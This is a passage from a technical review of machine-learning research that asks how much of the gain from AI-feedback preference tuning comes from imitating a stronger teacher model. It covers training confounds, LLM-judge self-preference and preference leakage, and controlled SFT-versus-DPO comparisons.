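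Imitation alone gains 8 points and preference tuning alone gains 6. Together they gain 10 rather than 14, so either method could have supplied 4 of those points. Perhaps both teach the student to finish its answers properly, or perhaps the test leaves little room for improvement above 60. Averaging each method's added gain over the two orders in which the methods can be added gives imitation 6 points and preference tuning 4. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, splits the overlap equally by convention, and the four scores don't show that an equal split is right. It is more informative to report that 4 points need imitation, 2 need preference tuning and 4 could come from either.

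The overlap can also be negative. If the student scored 68 after both imitation and preference tuning, imitation would account for 8 points if counted first and 12 if counted last. This might happen if the student had to imitate the teacher before it could write answers good enough for preference tuning to work on.

Many practical questions can be answered without dividing the gain. A developer who may lose access to the teacher wants to know how much its answers add to preference tuning, which is 4 points in the table. One who already trains on the teacher's answers wants to know how much preference tuning adds, which is 2 points. Sharma and colleagues asked something close to the second question, and found that AI feedback adds little once the stronger model has written the SFT answers. AI feedback could still be useful by itself.

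### Other differences between the runs

Prompts are the easiest thing to hold fixed. Sharma and colleagues used one set of instructions for all their methods, and Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and starting checkpoint of Tülu 3 when they removed its stronger models. If the prompts differed, a student might improve because its prompts happened to resemble the test.

Students trained on the same prompts still don't all get the same amount of data. With 10,000 prompts, SFT uses 10,000 answers and preference tuning uses 20,000. Matching the number of answers instead would leave preference tuning with half the prompts. Preference tuning also usually needs some SFT first, which uses up data. Sharma and colleagues used 10% of their prompts for SFT and 90% for preferences, after finding with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that SFT on all the prompts was hardly better than SFT on a tenth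 of them. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares the two methods under a fixed budget, with exactly the same data in each training run.

Training compute also differs. As a rule of thumb, computing an update takes twice as much compute as running the model on the answer. If running the model on one answer takes one unit, SFT takes three units per answer. DPO takes six for the two answers in a pair, plus two to run the reference model on them, unless developers have stored its probabilities. One pass over the same prompts can thus take nearly three times as much compute with DPO. No single choice equalizes prompts, answers and compute, so a careful study would report at least two comparisons, each matched on a different quantity.

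A comparison must also hold tuning effort fixed, which is easier to overlook. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes with a dense grid of hyperparameter settings. DPO's results depended strongly on the learning rate and $\beta$, and Mahadik concludes that developers must tune both for each model, dataset and test. If a researcher tunes one method carefully and runs the other at its default settings, the first can appear better only because of the tuning.

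Giving both methods the same settings does not solve this. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (Zhu, 2026) compared two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter student to match a 7-billion-parameter teacher on school mathematics. One used every token of the student's answers, and the other used only the 5% where the two models' predictions differed most. Training on every token scored 10.1 points higher at one learning rate, but only 5.1 points higher at half that rate. Both were distillation methods. SFT and DPO differ from each other more than these two methods do, so there is little reason to expect one learning rate to suit both.

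*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares SFT with DPO on the same kind of mathematics at two model sizes. SFT beat DPO by 5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and DPO beat SFT by 7 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. Li used the same code and learning rate throughout, but the SFT students learned from reference solutions, while the DPO students learned from pairs that the models had written themselves. The comparison therefore changes the data along with the algorithm, and the shared learning rate may have favoured one algorithm.

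Tuning the earlier stages also matters. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), lowering only the SFT learning rate significantly improved results after DPO. Careful tuning can also remove apparent differences between methods. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares several versions of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. Once each version had a suitable learning rate, all reached similar peak performance, and on one small model the best beat the second best by 0.02%.

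Answer length affects the evaluation more than the training. DPO tends to make answers longer, and model judges tend to favour long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that DPO raised the win rates of Tülu 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters even when the test compared answers of similar length, but raised them more on the ordinary test. Imitation can have the same effect if the teacher's answers are longer than the student's. A study should therefore report the average answer length for every version of the student.

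The last confound is the student's earlier training. Many students have already learned from a strong model's answers before the experiment begins, so they have less left to gain from imitation. In *Olmo 3*, for example, further SFT on the chosen answers lowered every score while DPO on the pairs raised them, and the report describes this as a gain "even when imitation is saturated". If imitation is saturated, a zero or negative result from SFT is little evidence of how much imitation contributed to the finished model. Starting from a model with no instruction training reduces the problem but does not remove it, because web text now contains many answers written by language models.

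### When the evaluator resembles the teacher

If a judge favours answers that resemble its own, a student can raise its score by imitating the judge without becoming any better. This is a risk whenever the teacher is also the judge, as GPT-4 was for Zephyr.

There is good evidence that judges favour their own answers, but less agreement on how much. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge answers, including their own, against criteria that a program could check. They counted how often a judge passed an answer that had failed. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to make this mistake with its own code than with code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The bias was usually much smaller, and on a test of following instructions it was statistically significant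 for only two judges. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, self-preference moved scores by up to about 10 points out of 100. Pombal and colleagues had no true answers for HealthBench, so they measured the bias against a majority vote of five of the 12 models, one from each family. This probably understates the bias, because every family had a vote.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the evidence for self-preference reflects confusion rather than favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong probably also struggles to judge answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer by accident. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still voted for it. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond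 this control. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 points more than for other models' inferior answers. Some larger models kept a sizeable bias, such as Qwen2.5 72B, which favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points on MMLU.

A student's answers are not the judge's own, so these results are only indirect evidence about how teachers judge their students. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this case directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each model's answers. Both were versions without instruction training, so the students would not already have learned from some other model's answers. They then compared the students in pairs on two tests of open-ended answers, with each student's teacher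 judging in turn.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $\bar W_i$ be that student's average win rate over the two judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

The score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. If two students were evenly matched overall, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other's teacher. The scores were also high for the students of Llama and Gemini, at 16.4% and 21.9%, but close to zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

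Li and colleagues then varied how the teacher and judge were related and how the student learned. The table shows averages over the two tests for Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original pair of judges.

| Arrangement | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge is the teacher, SFT | 23.6% |
| Judge taught the teacher, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Judge taught the teacher, different prompts | 22.3% |
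| Judge is a close relative of the teacher | 8.9% |
| Judge is an older relative of the teacher | 2.8% |
| Judge only labelled pairs, DPO | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers appeared as examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

Preference tuning may still be prone to leakage despite the low figure for DPO, because the teachers supplied only labels in that run, and in many pipelines they also write the chosen answers. The result does suggest that leakage is much stronger through answers than through labels. If so, a related evaluator would favour SFT on the teacher's answers over preference tuning without a teacher, and comparing the two would not cancel the bias. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator adds 3 points to the score of any student trained on the teacher's answers. Without this bonus, the four scores are 50, 55, 56 and 57. Imitation's average share drops from 6 points out of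 10 to 3 out of 7, and preference tuning becomes the larger cause of the gain.

This complicates the results of Sharma and colleagues, who used one model, with one prompt template, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the students. They thought this setup favoured AI feedback, which made it surprising that SFT did as well. But in the SFT runs that did as well, the evaluator had also written the training answers, so the setup may have helped SFT even more.

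The leakage score can be positive even when neither judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o's student really is better, and GPT-4o, judging accurately, picks it in 70% of comparisons. If the other judge guesses at random, it picks each student 50% of the time, and the leakage score is 21%. Li and colleagues define leakage as a difference between judges of comparable ability, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash may not have been comparable.

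*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check, though its tests covered models from the judge's own family rather than students. Judges from four model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, compared answers from all four over 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Gemma's answers got 45.9% support from the other judges and 54.3% from the Gemma judge, which guessing cannot explain because it would have moved the figure toward 50%, not past it. On the subset of pairs where two human raters agreed, controlling for their verdict left the effect unchanged.

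They also found a plausible mechanism. A judge gave each token of an answer from its own family about twice the probability it gave to tokens from other families, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. SFT trains a student to write text to which its teacher assigns high probability, so a teacher acting as judge could easily favor its student's answers in the same way. Consistent with this, when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their distinctive style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But a judge and its student may also share reasonable standards for a good answer, and comparing judges cannot distinguish this from bias without some outside measure of quality.

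### Remedies for a biased evaluator

Tests with known answers are the best protection, because checking a number or running a program gives no credit for style. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions. Format can still affect scores on these tests, though. In Li's comparison of algorithms, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on school mathematics when the grader required a particular layout, and 62.9% when it accepted the correct number in other forms. Training on a teacher's neatly formatted solutions could therefore raise the score a lot without improving the student's arithmetic. Researchers can detect this by grading every version of the model both ways. But they cannot use known answers to measure most of what people want from a conversation, which is where imitation and preference learning may differ most.

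For open-ended answers, the obvious remedy is to use an unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026) requires every judge to come from a different company than the model under test. Here the judge must also be unrelated to the teacher, which is harder to guarantee because few companies disclose whose answers they trained on, and the results for judges that had taught the teacher show that leakage can pass through an intermediate model. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) separates the models used for training and evaluation, but states that "leakage-free" describes only the experiment and not the pre-training data. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Reporting each judge's scores separately would be more informative than an average, because a gain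 that appears only with judges related to the teacher is suspicious.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict seems less reliable. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends it, along with using stronger judges. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent benefits after adding their control, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on instruction-following. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on human-labelled comparisons, measuring how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its own students than their opponents. Reasoning reduced this difference only from 17.8 to 15.6 points, whereas adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

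Length control, best known from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), corrects for one specific bias. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, then calculates the win rate with that difference set to zero. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. But a method that ranks many different models well may not be accurate to within a few points when comparing two versions of one student. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), telling a model to write longer or shorter answers moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction also does not adjust for other features of the teacher's style.

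Human raters are unrelated to the teacher model, but style influences them too. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, note that users often rate eloquent, well-formatted answers higher even when these are less helpful. If the teacher writes this way, people may also favor its student's answers. Raters also disagree with each other, and the two whom Awuni and colleagues retained gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. Small differences would take many comparisons to detect even if raters agreed, since a win rate of 53% is two standard errors from an even result only after about 1,100 comparisons. Human ratings are probably most useful for checking whether an unrelated judge and the teacher disagree because of quality or because of style.

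### Measuring imitation directly

Three other measurements look more closely than scores at what changed in the student.

One is accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of unseen pairs in which the student ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. High accuracy suggests that the student has learned a general preference and not just memorised its training pairs. But with DPO the ranking is usually based on how much each answer's probability has changed, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that this ranking often doesn't match which answer the student is more likely to write. Mahadik likewise found that the settings with the lowest held-out loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best test scores.

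Held-out accuracy is also ambiguous when the teacher wrote every chosen answer, since a student can succeed by recognising the author. Authorship is often easy to detect. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell which of their three students had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The remedy is to include pairs in which the teacher's answer is the worse one, because a student should get these wrong if it learned to recognise the teacher rather than quality.

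The probability that the student gives to the teacher's answers can understate or overstate imitation, though it seems a more direct measure. DPO can make even the chosen answers less probable, while the student might still adopt the teacher's tone or layout in different wording. The teacher's answers may also become more probable just because they are correct and the student has learned to answer correctly. A fairer measure would compare their change in probability with that of answers from an equally good model that played no part in the training. If the teacher's answers gain more probability per token than the other model's, the student has moved toward the teacher in particular.

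Comparing mistakes avoids part of this difficulty, because a student learns a wrong answer only if something teaches it that answer. If a student and its teacher both miss a four-option question, and the three wrong options are equally plausible, they would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. A higher rate might indicate copying, but usually one wrong option is more plausible than the others, and models trained on similar text tend to choose it. The rate may even rise as a student improves without copying, because the questions it still gets wrong are the ones that mislead most models. Researchers therefore need to know how often the student shared the teacher's mistakes before training, and how often it shares those of an unrelated model with similar accuracy. Even a rate above both would not prove imitation, because a teacher that only labels pairs can also pass on a mistake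 by preferring the wrong answer.

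## Training directly on the stronger model's answers

The simplest test for imitation is to drop the comparisons and train the student only on the stronger model's answers. Sharma and colleagues applied this test to AI feedback in early 2024, when many open chat models followed a recipe like Zephyr's.

They used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that already contains GPT-3.5's answers, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in up to four ways. In the table, "strong model" means GPT-4 in some runs and Claude in others.

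| Training | SFT answers | Answers in each pair | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, all prompts | | |
| SFT on GPT-3.5, then feedback | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-3.5 and the student, 90% of prompts | Strong model |
| SFT on the strong model | Strong model, all prompts | | |
| SFT on the strong model, then feedback | Strong model, 10% of prompts | Strong model and the student, 90% of prompts | Strong model |

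The strong model was also the evaluator. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, it compared the student's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older version of GPT-3.

Feedback beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers by more than 10 percentage points for most base models. The exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4's feedback, which improved only modestly. But SFT alone on the strong model's answers matched or beat feedback for every base model. When the strong model supplied both the SFT answers and the preference labels, feedback added little or nothing. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse after feedback than after SFT on Claude's answers.

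Sharma and colleagues concluded that feedback clearly beats SFT only if the base model is good enough and the model that labels the pairs is stronger than the one that wrote the SFT answers. In their abstract, they attribute the gains of existing pipelines "virtually entirely" to the second condition. Elsewhere they write "partly", which their evidence supports better.

### Whether the first gain was imitation

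If SFT on GPT-4's answers reaches the same score as training on GPT-4's feedback, a developer who can get the answers may not need the feedback. But equal scores wouldn't show that the students trained with feedback improved by imitating GPT-4.

In the runs that started from GPT-3.5's answers, the students could hardly have imitated GPT-4, because it wrote none of the text they trained on. It labelled about 41,000 pairs, which at one bit each comes to about five kilobytes. Those labels might have passed on a little of GPT-4's style if GPT-4 tended to favour answers that resembled its own, but the evidence in the previous section suggests that labels pass on much less style than answers do. Imitation of GPT-3.5 doesn't explain the gain either, because the students trained with feedback did better than students that had imitated GPT-3.5 on every prompt.

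So the first gain probably came mostly from the comparisons, though not necessarily from GPT-4's judgement. Each pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student, and GPT-3.5's was presumably better most of the time. DPO could have moved the student toward GPT-3.5's way of answering and then past it, as in the earlier example of a student overshooting its teacher. If so, labels that always favoured GPT-3.5 would have worked nearly as well as GPT-4's. The student may also have gained by writing longer answers, since these win rates predate AlpacaEval's length correction. Sharma and colleagues report no run with fixed or random labels, which would have helped separate these explanations.

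Their other main result, that feedback adds little once the strong model has written the SFT answers, has a different weakness. Each pair in those runs matched GPT-4's answer against the student's, and GPT-4 presumably preferred its own nearly every time. Pan and colleagues' analysis of online DPO implies that when the rejected answers come from the student itself, DPO starts off behaving much like SFT on the chosen answers. The resemblance should fade during training, because here the student wrote its answers only once. The experiment therefore came close to comparing imitation with imitation, so a small difference is expected and is only weak evidence about pairs in which the student wrote both answers.

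The design also used feedback in place of SFT on 90% of the prompts, rather than adding feedback after SFT on all of them. These runs therefore don't show whether a developer who has already trained on all of GPT-4's answers should collect preferences on new prompts.

Tuning may have favoured SFT slightly, because Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one learning rate and one $\beta$ (0.05) for DPO. The choice of evaluator may also have favoured SFT, as the previous section explained.

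### Why feedback might fall short

To explain their results, Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions and each action earns a reward. Their 100 actions stood for 100 possible answers. The teacher's choices clustered around the 80th percentile of reward and the student's around the 40th. They trained one copy of the student to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's choices. For a second copy, they drew 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled each pair by the true reward, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model and computed the RLHF optimum with $\beta=0.1$.

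Feedback improved the student, but imitation earned a higher average reward, even though the imitator's choices varied more. Feedback did less well because the student almost never tried the good actions, so the labels had almost none to reinforce.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is only a small obstacle here. At $\beta=0.1$ the optimum multiplies each action's probability by $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If the student starts out picking one action a million times less often than another, the two become equally likely when the rare action's reward is higher by 1.4, which in the Bradley-Terry model means it wins about 80% of comparisons with the other. But with 500,000 pairs the student would probably never have sampled the rare action, so the reward model would have no data on it. A lower $\beta$ would in theory move the student further from the starting model,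 but Sharma and colleagues note that it would then start to exploit errors in the learned reward.

This is a good explanation of how feedback can help less than imitation when the student writes both answers. It fits the paper's language-model runs less well, because a teacher wrote one answer in every pair. When that teacher was GPT-4, each pair contained the kind of answer that the student in the bandit setting never found, and feedback still added little.

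Another of their experiments also counts against the bandit account. They swapped two students' preference data, training Llama 7B on pairs containing Mistral 7B's answers and vice versa. Llama scored 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral scored 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Changing the student moved the score by 23.5 points, but changing the source of the pairs moved it by only 2.6, or about one standard error. If a lack of good answers had been holding Llama back, Mistral's should have helped more. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what a student gains from preferences depends on what its base model already represents.

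The swap was small, though. If the pairs followed their usual recipe, GPT-3.5 still wrote half the answers, and Mistral 7B may not have been enough better than Llama 7B to matter.

They do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, where the advantage of preference learning over SFT is well documented. People asked to write example answers may not bother to make them long and detailed, yet they may prefer such answers when they see them. Training on human comparisons can then still improve a model after SFT on human answers. This is the same mismatch between writer and judge as when GPT-3.5 writes the answers and GPT-4 compares them, except that developers have no better human writer to turn to. Comparing two answers is also cheaper than writing one when a person does it, but may be more expensive when a model does, because the model has to read both answers first.

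### The Zephyr ablation

Tunstall and colleagues had published a similar control a few months earlier and got the opposite result. They ran both DPO and SFT from the checkpoint trained on GPT-3.5's dialogues. DPO on UltraFeedback raised its MT-Bench score, while SFT on that dataset's best-scored answers lowered it (see the first section).

The two results are compatible because the answers came from different sources. GPT-4 wrote every answer in Sharma and colleagues' best SFT runs, but at most about a quarter of Zephyr's chosen answers, and some of the rest were probably no better than what the student could already write. Imitating such answers can make the student worse, but DPO can still learn from how they differ from the rejected ones. Zephyr's gain from DPO is therefore hard to explain as imitation of the full set of chosen answers.

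This is still a single experiment, tested on only 160 questions. The paper's SFT learning rate was 40 times its DPO learning rate, so if the second SFT pass used that rate, it may have changed the already trained model more than necessary. Pan and colleagues found that further SFT on chosen answers, each the best of five for its prompt, helped a similar-sized student a lot.

Tunstall and colleagues also tried DPO on Mistral 7B without SFT. The resulting model performed "terribly", and they concluded that a model can't learn from feedback without SFT first. More recent experiments suggest that some base models can.

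### Pairs written entirely by the teacher

If a teacher writes both answers in a preference pair, its style appears in both and mostly cancels, so a gain over SFT is unlikely to come from copying that style. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) ran such a comparison in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, using solutions left over from training two teachers on mathematics. During that training, each teacher attempted every problem 16 times and a program marked each attempt right or wrong.

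Five small students were trained either by SFT on a random correct solution to each problem or by DPO on a random correct solution paired with a random wrong one. The first teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the second was a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Student | Before | SFT, first teacher | DPO, first teacher | SFT, second teacher | DPO, second teacher |
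|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 41.7 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 62.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.3 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 37.9 | 47.5 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.8 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 13.6 | 5.0 |

DPO did better for three of the five students with the first teacher, but for only one with the second. Some difference in authorship probably remained, because the correct solutions would have come more often from later, better versions of the teacher. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

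DPO matched or beat SFT for most students once Tiwari and colleagues chose the solutions more carefully and ordered the problems from easy to hard. From each teacher's attempts, they kept the correct solution and the wrong solution to which the teacher assigned the highest probability. But the better data helped SFT too. For Qwen2.5 1.5B with the first teacher, SFT rose from 46.3 to 51.3 while DPO barely changed, so DPO's lead shrank from 5.9 points to 1.2. For this student, better-chosen correct answers provided much of the gain that had seemed to come from the rejected answers.

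The failures were more consistent. DPO fell well behind SFT for the students that had assigned the chosen solutions the lowest probability before training, especially Gemma 2 2B. Tiwari and colleagues offer an explanation from earlier work. The DPO loss starts at the same value no matter how improbable both answers are, and its gradient shrinks as training widens the gap between their log-probabilities. If the solutions are 1,000 tokens long and the rejected one becomes about 5% less probable per token relative to the chosen one, their changes in log-probability differ by about 50. At $\beta=0.1$, the value inside $\sigma$ is then about 5, and the weight on further updates has dropped from 0.5 to below 0.01. A student that assigns both solutions very low probability can reach this point by making the rejected one even less probable, without learning to write the chosen one.

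If this is correct, some SFT beforehand should help, and it did. After SFT on only 519 problems, the ones that the first teacher always solved, and then DPO on the rest, Gemma reached 17.1, compared with 4.3 for DPO alone on the same pairs. But plain SFT on random correct solutions had already reached 18.6, so there is no sign that Gemma gained anything from the wrong answers, even with SFT first. For the three students that had found the solutions more probable, the extra SFT changed the score by at most three points in either direction. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that, for a model that works with images, SFT on the chosen answers made later DPO more stable when the pairs had been collected for a different family of models.

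*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used SFT and then DPO from the start. Its student models solve reasoning problems by translating them into logical formulas and sending these to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The teacher, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, wrote every training example. SFT used the teacher's accepted attempts, which had to reach the right answer and make real use of the solver. DPO then paired accepted attempts with failed or poorly supported ones.

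Ganguly and colleagues mainly measure reliability by how often a student solves a problem on all four attempts. Over 7,254 problems, this rate rose from 64.1% to 89.2% after SFT and to 91.7% after DPO for a 4-billion-parameter student. For the 9-billion-parameter student, it rose from 85.8% to 92.3% and then to 93.4%. SFT slightly lowered the 27-billion-parameter student's rate, from 97.7% to 97.1%, and DPO raised it to 98.6%. They credit preference tuning with making the students more stable and efficient.

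A further control weakens that claim. On five hard benchmarks, they compared DPO with giving the 4-billion-parameter student more SFT, using the same amount of computation. The share of problems solved on all four attempts was 40.9% after the original SFT, 43.9% after DPO and 44.0% after the additional SFT. Average accuracy rose more with DPO, from 58.5% to 60.3%, than with additional SFT, which raised it to 59.1%. So for this student the gain in reliability seems to have come from training for longer. The SFT loss had already levelled off before the additional training, so a flat loss is poor evidence that a student has nothing left to gain from imitation.

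### Code completion without a teacher to copy

SFT can also perform comparably to preference learning when no stronger model wrote the chosen answers. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fill gaps in code without using functions or variables that don't exist. The chosen answer was the line a human developer had written. GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote the rejected answers, which were deliberately plausible mistakes, such as a call to a function with a made-up name.

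They compared SFT on the chosen lines with DPO and ORPO, using the same 100,000 examples for all three. ORPO adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss. The table shows how often two Qwen2.5-Coder students reproduced the developer's code exactly on Delulu, a test for invented names.

| Student | Before | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
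| 7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 24.2 |

SFT and ORPO scored about the same, while DPO made both students much worse than before training. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to DPO students writing past the end of the gap. But cutting each answer to the correct number of lines raised DPO's score only to 16.9 for the smaller student and 25.8 for the larger. The extra lines are at most a small part of the problem on this test, although students could also have added extra text within a line, which this cut would not remove.

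They also suggest that SFT did so well because the rejected answers had identified the difficult examples. This can't explain the main result, because that run did not select examples by difficulty. The SFT students learned only from developers' code. So when SFT on chosen answers matches a preference method, it may be because the chosen answers are good, whoever wrote them.

### Why the controls disagree

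The studies differ in too many ways to attribute their results to any single condition with certainty, but comparing them side by side makes some possible causes easier to see.

| Comparison | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | SFT first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, strong model in every role | Nearly always the strong model's | Student's | Yes | Feedback adds little |
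| Tunstall and colleagues | Best of four, mixed pool | Another of the four | Yes | DPO ahead |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Teacher's correct solutions | Teacher's wrong solutions | No | Depends on student and teacher |
| Ganguly and colleagues, equal computation | Teacher's accepted attempts | Teacher's failed or weak attempts | Yes | Equal reliability |
| Erfanian and colleagues | Developers' code | Stronger models' mistakes | Apparently not | ORPO equal, DPO collapses |

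DPO did badly only on students that hadn't had SFT first, which fits the idea that the chosen answers need to be reasonably probable under the student model. This probably explains the poor result for Gemma 2 2B, and perhaps DPO's failure on the untuned Mistral 7B. It doesn't explain the poor results for the code models, which already wrote the developer's exact line more than 40% of the time.

The collapse may have happened because the two answers were so similar. If they differ by only one invented name, most of their tokens, including the marker that ends the answer, have little effect on the DPO loss. The loss can then fall, as in the earlier examples, while both answers become less likely and text that appears in neither becomes more likely. SFT and ORPO prevent this because both directly reward the developer's whole line. Poor settings could also have caused the collapse, and the obvious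 check would be a search over learning rates and $\beta$.

How well SFT works seems to depend on whether the chosen answers are consistently better than the student's own. GPT-4's answers were consistently better than those of the students Sharma and colleagues trained, and the developers' code was consistently better than what the small code models wrote. Zephyr's mixed pool is the only case in the table where many chosen answers may not have been better than the student's, and it is also where DPO most clearly beat SFT. This suggests that preference tuning helps most when good answers are scarce but someone can still tell better answers from worse ones.

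SFT on chosen answers also makes some use of preferences, because someone has already picked the good answers and discarded the rest. This complicates all of these comparisons. In Ganguly and colleagues, for example, the teacher solved only 48% of its training problems from AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission puzzles, on all three attempts. After SFT and DPO on the teacher's selected attempts, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 56% of the test problems on all four attempts. A tie between SFT and DPO therefore means that the rejected answers added nothing, but selecting the good answers may still have mattered a great deal. Among the studies here that trained on a teacher's answers, only Sharma and colleagues used them without selecting the good ones, so theirs is the purest test of imitation.

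## Changing who writes the preferred and rejected answers

Another kind of experiment keeps the prompts and the comparisons fixed and changes only who writes the two answers in each pair. If a gain comes from imitating a teacher, it should appear whenever the teacher's answers are the preferred ones, regardless of which answers are rejected.

### Four kinds of pair from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the clearest experiment of this kind. They built four preference datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to train one student model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for conversation.

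| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own answers | The better of two from the student, with GPT-4-turbo as judge | The other one |
| Other models' answers | The preferred answer in an existing UltraFeedback pair | The other answer in that pair |
| Revisions | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the student's answer | The student's original |
| Fresh answers | GPT-4-turbo's own answer to the prompt | The student's answer |

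In the second dataset, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models that rank below the student in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. The last two datasets differ in whether GPT-4-turbo saw the student's answer before writing.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the student on each dataset with SFT on the chosen answers, with DPO, and with their own losses, called anchored preference optimization (APO). DPO controls only the difference between the two answers' probabilities, while APO also controls whether each probability rises or falls. One version, APO-zero, raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The other, APO-down, lowers both, but lowers the rejected answer's more. It suits datasets whose chosen answers are worse than what the student already writes.

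The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions on which GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a response matches the known answer. The student started at 41.45% on the June 2024 version. The table shows the best change in percentage points.

| Dataset | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own answers | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Other models' answers | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
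| Revisions | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Fresh answers | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

These figures are optimistic because each run made 18 passes over its data, and the table reports whichever of the 18 checkpoints scored best on the test itself. With 988 questions, a single score also has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the largest contrasts reappear on the August 2024 version, which has different questions. On that version, APO-zero on revisions gained 5.95 points, while on fresh answers DPO lost 3.10 and SFT gained 5.05. DPO on revisions was less consistent, gaining 0.55 points on the June version and 5.05 on the August version.

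GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in the last two datasets, yet DPO did better training on the revisions and SFT did better training on the fresh answers. This held on both versions of MixEval-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2. If preference tuning were mostly imitation, DPO should also have done better with the fresh answers, since they were the better ones to imitate.

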